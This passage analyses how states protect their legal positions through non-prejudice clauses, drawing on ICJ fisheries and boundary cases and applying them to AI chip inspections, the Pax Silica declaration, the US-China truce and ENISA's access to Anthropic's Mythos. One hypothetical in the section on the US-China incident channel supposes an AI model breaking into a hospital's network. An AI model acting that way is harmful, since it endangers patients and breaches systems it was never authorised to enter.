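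### What the British reservation did not save

The clause protected the United Kingdom's legal claim, but the United Kingdom still made concessions. The agreement's terms were based on a British catch of about 130,000 tonnes a year, well below the 170,000 tons allowed by the International Court of Justice's order. The United Kingdom also stopped asking the Court to declare that Iceland's interference with British trawlers was unlawful and required compensation, a decision the Court attributed to the interim agreement. The clause did not require this, but a state may drop a claim it has preserved because it wants calmer relations.

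The United Kingdom was still bound by the interim rules after it won the case. In July 1974 the Court held, by ten votes to four, that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British vessels from the disputed waters, and that both countries had to negotiate in good faith. Four days later, the British government welcomed the ruling and said it would continue to respect the interim agreement (Hansard, 1974). British counsel had already told the Court that the agreement would remain in force as a treaty and govern British fishing in the areas it covered until November 1975, unless the parties ended it sooner. Similarly, a ruling that a host state never owed the exporting state any inspections would not necessarily cancel the host state's promise to allow them for a year.

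In the same letter of January 1974, Iceland's foreign minister made a much broader reservation, writing that Iceland did not "accept or acquiesce in" any of the facts, allegations or legal contentions in the pleadings against it. The International Court of Justice held that such a general declaration could not cast doubt on facts that appeared to be established by documents, some of them from Iceland's own government.

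The letter was a one-sided statement by a state that had refused to appear, so its failure is weak evidence about clauses that both parties agree to. It does illustrate that a state can reserve its position on what a fact means in law, but the reservation does not stop the fact from being used as evidence. If inspection logs show that the host's officials compared every chip with the exporting state's licence conditions, the host can argue that they did so only for convenience, but the logs can still be used as evidence even if the host declares that it accepts nothing.

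### A fishing-boat agreement that acknowledged a boundary

In *Maritime Dispute (Peru v. Chile)* (2014), the International Court of Justice rejected Peru's argument that one of its own agreements was only a practical arrangement. Peru maintained that it and Chile had never agreed on a maritime boundary. Chile claimed that they had agreed on one that followed a parallel of latitude for at least 200 nautical miles out to sea.

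The decisive document was a short 1954 agreement between Chile, Ecuador and Peru about small fishing boats. Crews with poor instruments often crossed into a neighbour's waters by accident, and the penalties caused friction. The three states created a zone of tolerance, starting 12 nautical miles from the coast and extending 10 miles on either side of a parallel. A small boat that entered the zone by accident would not be committing a violation.

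An early proposal identified the parallel only by geography, as the one passing through the point on the coast that marked the two countries' boundary. The negotiators later changed this to "the parallel which constitutes the maritime boundary between the two countries". Both phrases put the zone in the same place on a chart, but with the second the negotiators also stated that a maritime boundary existed.

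Peru argued that the agreement was technical, limited in area and intended for a special and temporary purpose. The International Court of Justice agreed that its purpose was "narrow and specific", but held that the three states had nevertheless acknowledged in this binding agreement that a maritime boundary already existed. The text did not indicate when or how they had agreed on the boundary, so the Court inferred that they had reached a tacit agreement earlier.

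Peru also contended that the agreement concerned only its northern boundary, with Ecuador. The Court found nothing in the text to support this and noted that Peru had not applied the agreement in that limited way. Chile had pointed out that Peru invoked the agreement in 1962 when it complained about Chilean boats in Peruvian waters. A government that relies on an interim text will find it harder to argue later that the text never applied.

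Peru's argument that the 1954 agreement had a narrow purpose reduced the size of the concession, although it did not prevent the Court from finding one. As the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 27 January 2014* (2014) explains, the agreement did not specify the boundary's length, so the Court considered how far from shore small boats fished at the time. Their catch generally came from within 60 miles of the coast. The Court also considered other states' practice and the law of the sea in the 1950s, and concluded that the evidence did not place the agreed boundary beyond 80 miles, far short of Chile's claim.

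Nothing in the preamble and four articles that the International Court of Justice set out reserves any state's position on whether a boundary existed or where it ran. Two provisions do limit the agreement's effect. Article 2 provides that the tolerance for accidental presence does not recognise a right to fish in the zone deliberately. Article 4, a standard clause that the three states put into all six of their 1954 agreements, preserves the instruments they had adopted in 1952. The case therefore shows what can happen without a suitable clause. Such a clause might not have outweighed the agreement's plain wording, but it would have given Peru a much better argument.

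The Court's vice-president thought that it had read too much into the agreement. *Declaration of Vice-President Sepúlveda-Amor* (Sepúlveda-Amor, 2014) recalled that the Court had required "compelling" evidence of a tacit agreement on a permanent maritime boundary in an earlier case between Nicaragua and Honduras. The Court had also warned then that a provisional line which states find convenient for a time is different from an international boundary. In his view, the 1954 agreement suggested a possible boundary agreement but was not enough by itself to prove one. The main earlier instruments had not fixed a boundary, and the Court could not explain what had changed between 1952 and 1954. Much of the supposed boundary also ran through what were then high seas, where neither country had exclusive rights under international law.

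This criticism is strong, because the Court inferred a permanent boundary largely from a phrase meant to show fishermen where a zone was. Yet Sepúlveda-Amor voted for every part of the ruling and considered that years of state practice could reveal an agreed boundary where a single agreement could not. A drafter should plan for the majority's approach, which is the less forgiving of the two. In the chip-counting example, it is safer to identify the chips by model and serial number than as "chips subject to the exporting state's export regulations".

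### Practical arrangements and later conduct

Peru's argument would have been more useful in a dispute about subsequent practice. In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on how later agreements and conduct affect the reading of a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them and brought them to states' attention in its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), which annexes the final text. The conclusions explain rules of interpretation that bind states as customary law, though they are not themselves a treaty.

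Under conclusion 6 of the International Law Commission's final text, parties take no position on what a treaty means if they have "merely" agreed to set up a practical arrangement, or *modus vivendi*. Under the more cautious provisional version of 2014, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, such an arrangement was "not normally" a position on interpretation. A host state should cite the final wording rather than the draft because it is firmer.

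Conclusion 6 is consistent with the ruling against Peru because it concerns whether an arrangement shows how the parties read another treaty, whereas the Court was reading the words of the 1954 agreement itself. If a host and an exporting state have an older treaty on strategic goods, conclusion 6 helps the host argue that the inspections did not settle that treaty's meaning, but it does not help if the inspection arrangement itself describes the chips as under the exporting state's authority.

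In 2011 the United States and Mexico signed a memorandum on cross-border trucking without Canada, the third party to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). They specified that it was without prejudice to their rights and obligations under NAFTA. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) treats this wording and Canada's absence as signs of a practical arrangement between two parties, not an agreement on what NAFTA meant. This example is closer to AI than any of the fishing cases because the memorandum, like an arrangement on data centres, dealt with companies that operate across a border and the officials who regulate them. However, it is the Commission's own reading, not a tribunal's ruling.

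An older example suggests that a practical arrangement can still shape later agreements. The 1864 Geneva Convention required military ambulances to display a red cross. During its war with Russia in 1877–1878, the Ottoman Empire announced it would use a red crescent instead, and the other parties accepted this only for the duration of the conflict. The Commission considers that this temporary acceptance did not change the treaty obligation. By 1929, though, Turkey, Persia and Egypt could argue that other emblems were already established and that nobody had objected to them, and a new convention recognised the red crescent. A host state may similarly keep its legal position through a year of inspections and then find that everyone treats inspections as the starting point for the next agreement.

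Calling an arrangement non-binding does not remove the risk either. The International Law Commission accepts that a non-binding memorandum can contain an agreement on how to interpret a treaty, so its wording still matters.

If the parties have gone beyond a practical arrangement, the weight of their conduct under conclusion 9 depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how they repeat it. Twelve monthly inspections in which the host's officials tick a box marked "licence conditions met" would count for much more than one visit with no paperwork. Conclusion 7 gives the host some protection through a presumption that parties intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend it.

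Under conclusion 5, the relevant conduct is that of the state, including its legislature and courts. Private companies' conduct is not subsequent practice, although it can help a tribunal assess the practice of states. This matters for compute because companies own and run most data centres. An operator's decision to obtain a US licence to protect its chip supply does not show how the host government reads a treaty. The host government would face a greater risk of conceding authority if it directed the operator to obtain the licence, or if companies carried out the treaty on its behalf, since the International Law Commission accepts that their conduct may then count as state practice.

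### When silence counts as acceptance

Under the Commission's Conclusion 10, an agreement about a treaty's meaning requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept. One party's silence may amount to acceptance of another's practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Conclusion 10 concerns treaty interpretation, but the general test for acquiescence is much the same.

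A state's long silence can affect how a judge reads a treaty, as it did in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan River. The two countries disagreed in 2009 about whether an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate the river for purposes of "comercio" covered tourism. Most of the judges held that the parties must have meant the word's meaning to evolve over time. Judge Skotnikov disagreed with that reasoning but reached the same result because, as the International Law Commission recounts, Costa Rican tourism had continued for at least a decade and Nicaragua had never protested. Nicaragua had also consistently allowed the tourist boats through, which supported the same reading.

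A one-year arrangement leaves less time for a pattern of silence to form, but governments often renew temporary arrangements. Suppose the exporting state sends the host a report after each inspection, stating that the chips "remain subject to" its regulations. A non-prejudice clause gives the host a good reason for not answering every report. If the exporting state keeps sending reports after the arrangement has expired, or begins to claim authority over the data centre's customers in them, the clause may no longer explain the host's silence. A short written objection would take the host little effort.

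Conclusion 13 of the UN General Assembly text is more generous to states when an independent expert body interprets a treaty. A tribunal should not presume that a state accepts the interpretation merely because the state did not respond. If a treaty on model testing set up a panel of experts who served in a personal capacity, governments would not have to contest every legal remark in its reports. The rule does not cover inspectors or safety agencies that act for a government, so states need to pay more attention to statements from those bodies.

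### What carries over to compute and model access

The rules on reading treaties do not depend on the subject, so a tribunal would apply them to an agreement on chips as it does to one on fishing. A host state would have a good argument that it had conceded nothing if it copied the main features of the 1973 agreement: a short fixed term, an express statement that the dispute remained open, and a reservation that covered both the arrangement and its end. The Court's policy reason should also apply, at least where governments treat the chips or models as a matter of national security. It is less persuasive for an ordinary commercial dispute about renting servers.

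The Court's demanding standard of proof may not apply to interim AI arrangements. The Court requires compelling evidence of a tacit boundary agreement because a permanent maritime boundary is a matter of "grave importance". A tribunal might accept weaker evidence that a host state had agreed to apply another state's licence conditions to one shipment of chips. The host would probably also concede less, since accepting conditions on one shipment need not imply accepting them on the next.

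The law on authority over compute is less settled than the law on fishing zones was in 1974. In the Iceland fisheries case that year, the International Court of Justice looked at other states' fisheries agreements, including two made within the previous eight months, to decide which rights coastal states had in general. A future tribunal could treat AI arrangements as similar evidence of what authority governments accept over chips or models abroad. A reservation would help by recording that the parties cooperated without agreeing that the law required it.

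The largest difference is that there may be no court to interpret the clause. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. In the Iceland case, both had consented in the 1961 notes, which let either government refer a further extension to the Court. No international court has general authority over disputes about AI chips or models, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general. A host that wants a tribunal to enforce its reservation will usually have to negotiate for one in the arrangement.

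Such a provision has its own risks. The 1961 notes covered disputes "in relation to" an extension of Iceland's fishing limits. The International Court of Justice held that this included disagreements about conservation and preferential rights, because both had been part of the wider argument. If a host agreed to arbitrate disputes "in relation to inspections", the exporting state could ask the arbitrators to rule on whether its export law applied to the chips. A host that wants arbitration only for counting errors would need to exclude that larger question expressly. Even a favourable ruling might have little practical effect, as the United Kingdom found when Iceland ignored the Court's interim order.

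Without a court, the clause's main readers are the exporting state's own lawyers and officials. They may raise any of the four arguments when the host next applies for chips, and nobody will reject a bad one. A well-written reservation lets the host answer that its earlier cooperation proved nothing about jurisdiction, but the exporting state can still refuse the shipment.

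## Choosing the form of the arrangement and its signatories

Officials and lawyers who read a reservation will first ask what kind of document contains it and who signed that document. In the chip-counting example, the two governments could sign a treaty or a non-binding memorandum. They could instead make separate announcements, with the host saying it will admit inspectors and the exporting state saying it will approve more chips. Or an agency of the exporting state could make an access agreement directly with the company that runs the data centre. All four would get the chips counted, but they leave different evidence about who accepted whose authority.

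| Form | What could count as a concession | Is a reservation still needed? | What the parties lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding interim treaty | The treaty's wording and the way the parties apply it | Yes, in the treaty itself | Speed, and the freedom to stop |
| Non-binding memorandum or joint statement | Any description of whose rules apply | Yes, because "not legally binding" does a different job | A legal remedy if the other side stops performing |
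| Parallel unilateral steps | A public promise, or the reasons a government gives for its step | Yes, in each government's own announcement | An agreed record of what each side promised |
| Access agreement between a company and a public body | The public body's acceptance of terms that assume a foreign law applies | Yes, by the public body | Any commitment from the company's home government |

### Binding interim treaties

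A treaty is the safest place for a reservation because both sides accept the same words. The United Kingdom and Iceland included one in their 1973 fisheries agreement, and the International Court of Justice relied on it to allow the British claim to proceed. Careless descriptions are also riskiest in a treaty, because the parties have formally agreed to them.

A binding treaty takes longer to conclude and is less flexible than the looser forms. A government may need its parliament's approval, and it stays bound even if it later wins the argument about jurisdiction, as the United Kingdom did in 1974. AI developers release major models every few months, so a treaty on access to one model could enter into force after the model is obsolete. No government is known to have concluded a binding interim treaty on compute or model access, and recent arrangements have used the looser forms.

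A text can be binding even if its title is informal. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one. Governments that want a non-binding text should state in it that it is not binding.

### Memoranda and joint statements

A non-binding memorandum creates no legal duty to perform it, but lawyers can still cite it to a tribunal as evidence of what a government accepted. Suppose the host signs a memorandum stating that local operators "must comply with the exporting state's licence conditions". That sentence does not bind the host, but it is a written statement by the host's minister that the conditions apply. It could also support an estoppel argument if the exporting state relied on it.

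A statement that a text is non-binding does not replace a reservation of rights. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* stresses that the declaration is not legally binding and does not add to or alter the obligations of the states that endorse it. But that leaves open whether a state's endorsement is evidence of how it understands its existing legal obligations.

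A non-prejudice clause in a non-binding memorandum is also non-binding, so the exporting state would not breach a legal obligation by ignoring it. The clause would still be useful because it would show that neither government thought it was conceding anything by signing.

#### The Pax Silica declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. It began in December 2025, and by late June 2026 its members included India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration from December in full, and the Lithuanian government has posted a later version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. Neither version contains a non-prejudice clause or a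 statement that it is non-binding.

The later version is milder. The drafters removed a reference to President Trump's call for American economic leadership and changed "coercive dependencies" to "excessive dependencies". In December the signatories wanted to deploy "only" trusted networks and data centres, free from the control of countries of concern. The later text keeps the trusted networks but drops "only" and the reference to countries of concern. Softer wording gives a signatory less need to reserve its rights.

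In the later version, the signatories recognise the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. If a host state refused to help check chips against US licence conditions, an American official could cite that sentence. The host could answer that "respective" leaves each government with its own policies, and that recognising the importance of cooperation does not commit a government to any particular form of it. This is a good answer, but a non-prejudice sentence would have made it unnecessary.

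The EU put its reservation in a separate document. Before signing, the European Commission sent a statement to the Council, which represents the member states. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* quotes the statement at length. In it, the Commission described the declaration as "not legally binding" and the cooperation as "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union". It also reserved the division of powers between the EU and its members, and EU rules on export controls and foreign investment screening.

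The Commission's statement covers most of what a lawyer would want, but it is addressed to the EU's own governments. The United States answered the Commission's questions about the nature of the initiative, which might help to show a shared understanding, but the statement is otherwise one-sided. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the public notice of the signature on 25 June, mentions no reservation. A government in this position should also send its statement to the other signatories, because a state that receives a reservation without objecting will find it harder to dispute later.

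The EU's case also shows why the list of signatories matters. Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden are members alongside the EU, according to The National. Some member states had feared that Washington might try to divide them, Agence Europe reported. If one of them helped to enforce US chip controls, an American lawyer could cite its conduct as evidence of a European position on a subject that EU law partly governs. The Commission's reservation on the division of powers helps counter that argument only if the United States knows about it. Taiwan, which attended the December launch as a guest, raises a separate problem of recognition.

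The non-binding form had drawbacks for the EU. The Commission joined on the understanding that a 2025 joint statement with the United States guaranteed European access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this, but it cannot use the declaration to compel shipments. The form also reduced democratic control. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the procedure for international agreements, and Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that only the declaration's non-binding classification kept it outside that procedure and left the European Parliament without a role. The Council had already called the planned text a "non-binding instrument" in March, in the title of *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (Council of the EU, 2026).

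#### The US statement on chips for the UAE

A single word in a non-binding statement can harm a government's legal position. After US and Emirati officials met on 26 March 2026, the US State Department repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". It also acknowledged progress by G42, an Emirati AI company, on its "Regulated Technology Environment", a system for handling controlled US technology. The department emailed the statement to the press, and the passages published in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) do not reserve either government's legal position.

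The word "compliance" is a concern because it is unclear what G42 must comply with. If it means security standards that G42 accepted in order to buy chips, the UAE has conceded very little, but if it means US export regulations, the State Department has described those regulations as governing data centres in the Emirates. The UAE can point out that the State Department chose the words. That defence would weaken if Emirati officials repeated the phrase, or if they repeatedly failed to object to it in American statements while helping to implement the controls.

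### Parallel unilateral steps

Two governments that distrust each other can each change their own rules on the understanding that the other will do the same, so neither has to sign anything that mentions the other's authority. The United States and China did this after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The Affiliates Rule had extended US export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by them. It is an ambitious claim of prescriptive jurisdiction because it can restrict a subsidiary in a third country solely because of who owns it.

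The US legal acts and the notices from China's commerce ministry are public, but no joint text is known to be. The form of the US suspension served as a reservation of rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security left the wording of the Affiliates Rule intact and suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements return when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts again. The bureau also kept full authority to bring the rule back without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Nobody could reasonably read the suspension as an admission that the United States lacked authority over the subsidiaries.

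China's position has a different weakness, because an American lawyer could argue that Beijing treated the Affiliates Rule as valid by making concessions to get relief from it. China can reply that states often bargain to remove measures they consider unlawful. Its reply would be stronger if it said in its own announcement of the exchange that it considers the rule unlawful.

#### What happened when the year ended

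In late September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The announcement did not change US law. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) noted that the government had neither published a formal notice nor confirmed that the extension covered the Affiliates Rule. Companies had to prepare for both outcomes until the bureau published the extension on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension.

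The two sides' suspensions also end on different dates. China separately extended its suspension of a 2024 restriction, under which it would generally refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with military uses to the United States. UA.News' *China extends suspension of export restrictions for the US until January 27* gives the new end date as 27 January. If the Affiliates Rule came back on 11 January, China would have to choose between keeping its suspension in place for another 16 days and ending it earlier than it had publicly announced.

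The larger drawback of parallel steps is that they leave no agreed record of the bargain. According to Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Chinese officials regard any new US controls as a violation of the Busan agreement. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, in the middle of the extended truce. The United States can reply that it promised only to suspend particular measures, not to refrain from adding new ones. Without a common text, neither side can prove its version. A one-page joint list of the suspended measures would have helped, though it would have turned the parallel steps into a joint statement.

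Acting alone can also create legal duties. The preamble to the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* notes that states may be bound by formal declarations, informal conduct or, in certain situations, silence on which other states may reasonably rely. If the exporting state's president announced that it would "not apply its licence conditions in the host's territory", with no end date, the host could argue that this was a binding promise. The exporting state should announce a suspension with a fixed end and say that its view of its legal authority has not changed. The US rule has a fixed end, and its unchanged text largely serves as the statement about authority.

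#### The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

The two governments again described their agreement separately when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term the leaders had agreed to use for AI. China's foreign ministry published its own list of eight outcomes, which included the dialogue. No joint text of the arrangement is known to be public.

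The fact sheet does not define an incident. Suppose an American company's model, running on a Chinese company's servers, breaks into a hospital's network. If the United States reports it, China could say the United States has accepted responsibility for supervising the model abroad. If China reports it, the United States could treat the report as an invitation to investigate. The governments could avoid both readings by stating that a report implies neither responsibility nor jurisdiction.

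Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, published a reservation of a kind when he wrote on X that international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". The post is unilateral and does not mention jurisdiction, but it would make it hard to argue that the United States had joined the dialogue to accept shared rules.

Both governments protected themselves more effectively by leaving the disputed subject out. The US trade representative said his side had taken national security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks, and the Korea Times found no direct mention of export controls in either side's early summaries of the summit. At the 2024 AI safety talks in Geneva, by contrast, Chinese officials had tied progress to the removal of US chip controls, according to former American officials.

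China had regularly called for the controls to be removed since 2022, so its silence in September is weak evidence that it now accepts them. Triolo's simpler explanation is that neither government wants to acknowledge anything its domestic critics could call a concession. The argument for acquiescence would be stronger if China stayed silent for years while its companies applied for US licences.

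Separate announcements suit general political commitments better than technical ones. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compares the two governments' accounts of their May 2026 summit and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it, which she calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". Data-centre inspections could not work with that much ambiguity, because inspectors and operators need the same list of chips and rooms.

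### Access agreements between companies and public bodies

Governments often arrange model access directly with developers. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

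When the public body is foreign, it takes a greater risk by signing than the developer does. A developer cannot concede anything on behalf of its home government, so an American company's promise that a European agency needs no US licence does not bind the United States. But the agency's conduct can count as its government's. Software contracts often require the customer to obey US export law, and a foreign agency that signs such a term without comment gives the United States a document in which a public authority accepts that US law governs what it does at home. The agency could instead agree to specific security measures and record that the company considers itself subject to US law.

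The company's home government can also change the terms. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

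Section 3(c) is a domestic disclaimer and does not reserve any state's position against another. Its wording is still instructive because it resembles an international non-prejudice clause. It prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power but does not limit their powers under other laws. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, so a foreign agency that had read section 3(c) as a promise of unrestricted access would have been badly mistaken.

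Later practice cast more doubt on the disclaimer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the administration told companies in August it would not publish the framework. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* then relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, officials are running something close to a permit system under a text that disclaims one, and a foreign government should judge its chances of access by how those officials act.

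### How the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) got access to Mythos in September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic limited the April preview to selected, mostly American organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The UK's AI Security Institute was also allowed to test the model.

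The Commission pressed for access while insisting that it had legal powers of its own. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 May that the issue was not one of access or no access, and that the EU had adopted legislation allowing it to respond to such risks, according to Report's Russian-language news article *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Regnier also said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

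Together, these statements worked as a public reservation of rights. The Commission was negotiating for access that it expected to be able to demand within three months. An observer might have concluded from the negotiations that the Commission thought access depended on Anthropic's consent, but Regnier's remarks made that conclusion hard to defend.

#### The offer and the dispute over terms

Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join its testing programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

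Anthropic's offer to give ENISA access to its Mythos model did not settle the conditions of access. According to people cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. The answer would affect the EU's authority over its own networks, so an access agreement would have needed to protect the EU's position on those networks as well as on the model. The EU also had to create "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access", in the words of a source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

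#### The US restrictions

On 12 June, before the parties had agreed on terms, the Commerce Department's order stopped Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access without a licence. ENISA was still due to meet the company on 18 June. By then, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*, the talks had turned to whether ENISA could receive what Anthropic had offered without the company breaching the order.

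On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some reports instead describe ENISA as having lost access it already had.

European governments had to take the matter to Washington. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web (2026) reports. Asking for an exemption carries a legal risk, because a government normally asks to be excused from a rule it thinks is valid. The request should state that making it does not mean the government accepts that the rule applies to its agencies.

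The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain. A week later, the Commission presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and says the EU relies on negotiated access to American models.

#### Access in September

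On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and that the UK's institute had not received it either, according to a person familiar with the matter. The terms of ENISA's access are not known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they reserve anyone's legal position.

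The Commission had been able to demand access to models under the AI Act since 2 August. It has not said whether that power, or political pressure, brought about the agreement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* argues that a voluntary arrangement reached after months of talks sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers. This is right politically, and Anthropic or another developer may well expect to negotiate next time. The argument is weaker legally, because the power to demand access belongs to the Commission, acting through its AI Office, and ENISA is a separate agency. ENISA's acceptance of a voluntary offer is poor evidence that the Commission lacks that power, especially five weeks after the power took effect.

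The sequence of events gives the United States a better argument. ENISA received the model only after the United States lifted its restrictions, and an American lawyer could present this as European acceptance that US permission was necessary. The EU can reply that Anthropic was obeying its own government and that the EU had no practical way to make it do otherwise. The Commission's June objection that the controls should not be discriminatory adds little to that reply, because it did not challenge the US power to impose them.

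Anthropic could offer access but could not promise that its government would allow it. An agency that wants to keep its access after the next export order therefore needs a commitment from the company's home government as well as a contract with the company. The agency should reserve its position in both documents, since the contract may be worded as if US export law applies to the agency, and the government's commitment may look like a licence.

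## Drafting the non-prejudice clause

Once two governments have chosen a form for their arrangement, they still have to write the sentence that protects their positions. Many drafters would use a stock phrase such as "without prejudice to the legal position of either party", which is short and easy to agree on. But the other side's lawyers could argue that it covers the text of the arrangement and not the inspections under it, that the host had no legal position on remote access when it signed, or that the protection ended with the arrangement.

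A drafter can prevent these arguments by deciding six things: what the clause applies to, which positions it protects, whether a party may use the arrangement as evidence for or against a claim, whether the protection outlasts the arrangement, whether the clause rules out precedent and reliance, and whether it prevails over the operative rules (the provisions that govern the parties' conduct).

### Four models

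Seven of the twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 claimed parts of the continent, and some of their claims overlapped. Other countries recognise no claims, while the United States and Russia maintain a "basis of claim", according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. The signatories wanted to keep Antarctica peaceful and open to science, so they used article IV to set aside the question of who owned it. The full text of the article is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

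In the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers for five years while they negotiated further limits. Under article VII, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, the interim obligations "shall not prejudice the scope or terms" of any later limits.

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, provisional arrangements are without prejudice to the final boundary. The same sentence establishes this in article 74(3), which covers the zones where coastal states control fishing and other resources, and in article 83(3), which covers the seabed.

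The last model comes from Argentina and the United Kingdom, which fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and still dispute sovereignty over them. In October 1989 their delegations met in Madrid to restore consular relations and to discuss trade, fishing and ways to avoid military incidents. They agreed on a formula that let them discuss these subjects while leaving the sovereignty dispute aside, and recorded it in paragraph 2 of the British and Argentine Governments' *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989* (1989).

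| | Antarctic Treaty, article IV | SALT I, article VII | Law of the Sea Convention, articles 74(3) and 83(3) | Argentina–UK formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | The treaty's text, and acts while the treaty is in force | The obligations in the interim agreement | Provisional arrangements made while a boundary is unsettled | The October meeting, similar later meetings, and acts that carry out what they agree |
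| What it protects | Claims, possible claims, and views on other states' claims | The scope and terms of later arms limits | The final boundary | Both governments' positions on sovereignty and jurisdiction over named islands and waters |
| Does it expressly bar use as evidence for or against a claim? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does it outlast the arrangement? | Unclear | By implication, because it concerns later negotiations | Yes, because the rule is in a separate treaty | It has no end date |
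| Does it rule out precedent or reliance? | Not expressly | Precedent, for later arms limits | Precedent, for the final boundary | Not expressly |

None of the four specifies whether it prevails over the operative rules.

### The missing general rule for compute

The Law of the Sea Convention has a general non-prejudice rule that protects states in every provisional arrangement they make under articles 74(3) and 83(3), even if they forget to include a clause of their own. BIICL counts roughly 200 areas where neighbours' zones overlap without a final boundary, so the rule supports many negotiations.

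States often write the clause anyway. Algeria and Tunisia did so when they drew a provisional boundary in 2002, as did Ireland and the United Kingdom in 2001 for part of the seabed between them. The repetition helps show that a line on a chart is provisional. As BIICL notes, the general rule also has no equivalent for the territorial sea, the belt of water nearest the coast.

No known treaty contains such a rule for compute or model access. The closest substitutes are the International Law Commission's conclusion on practical arrangements and the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Iceland case. Both help a state answer particular arguments, but neither automatically protects every position.

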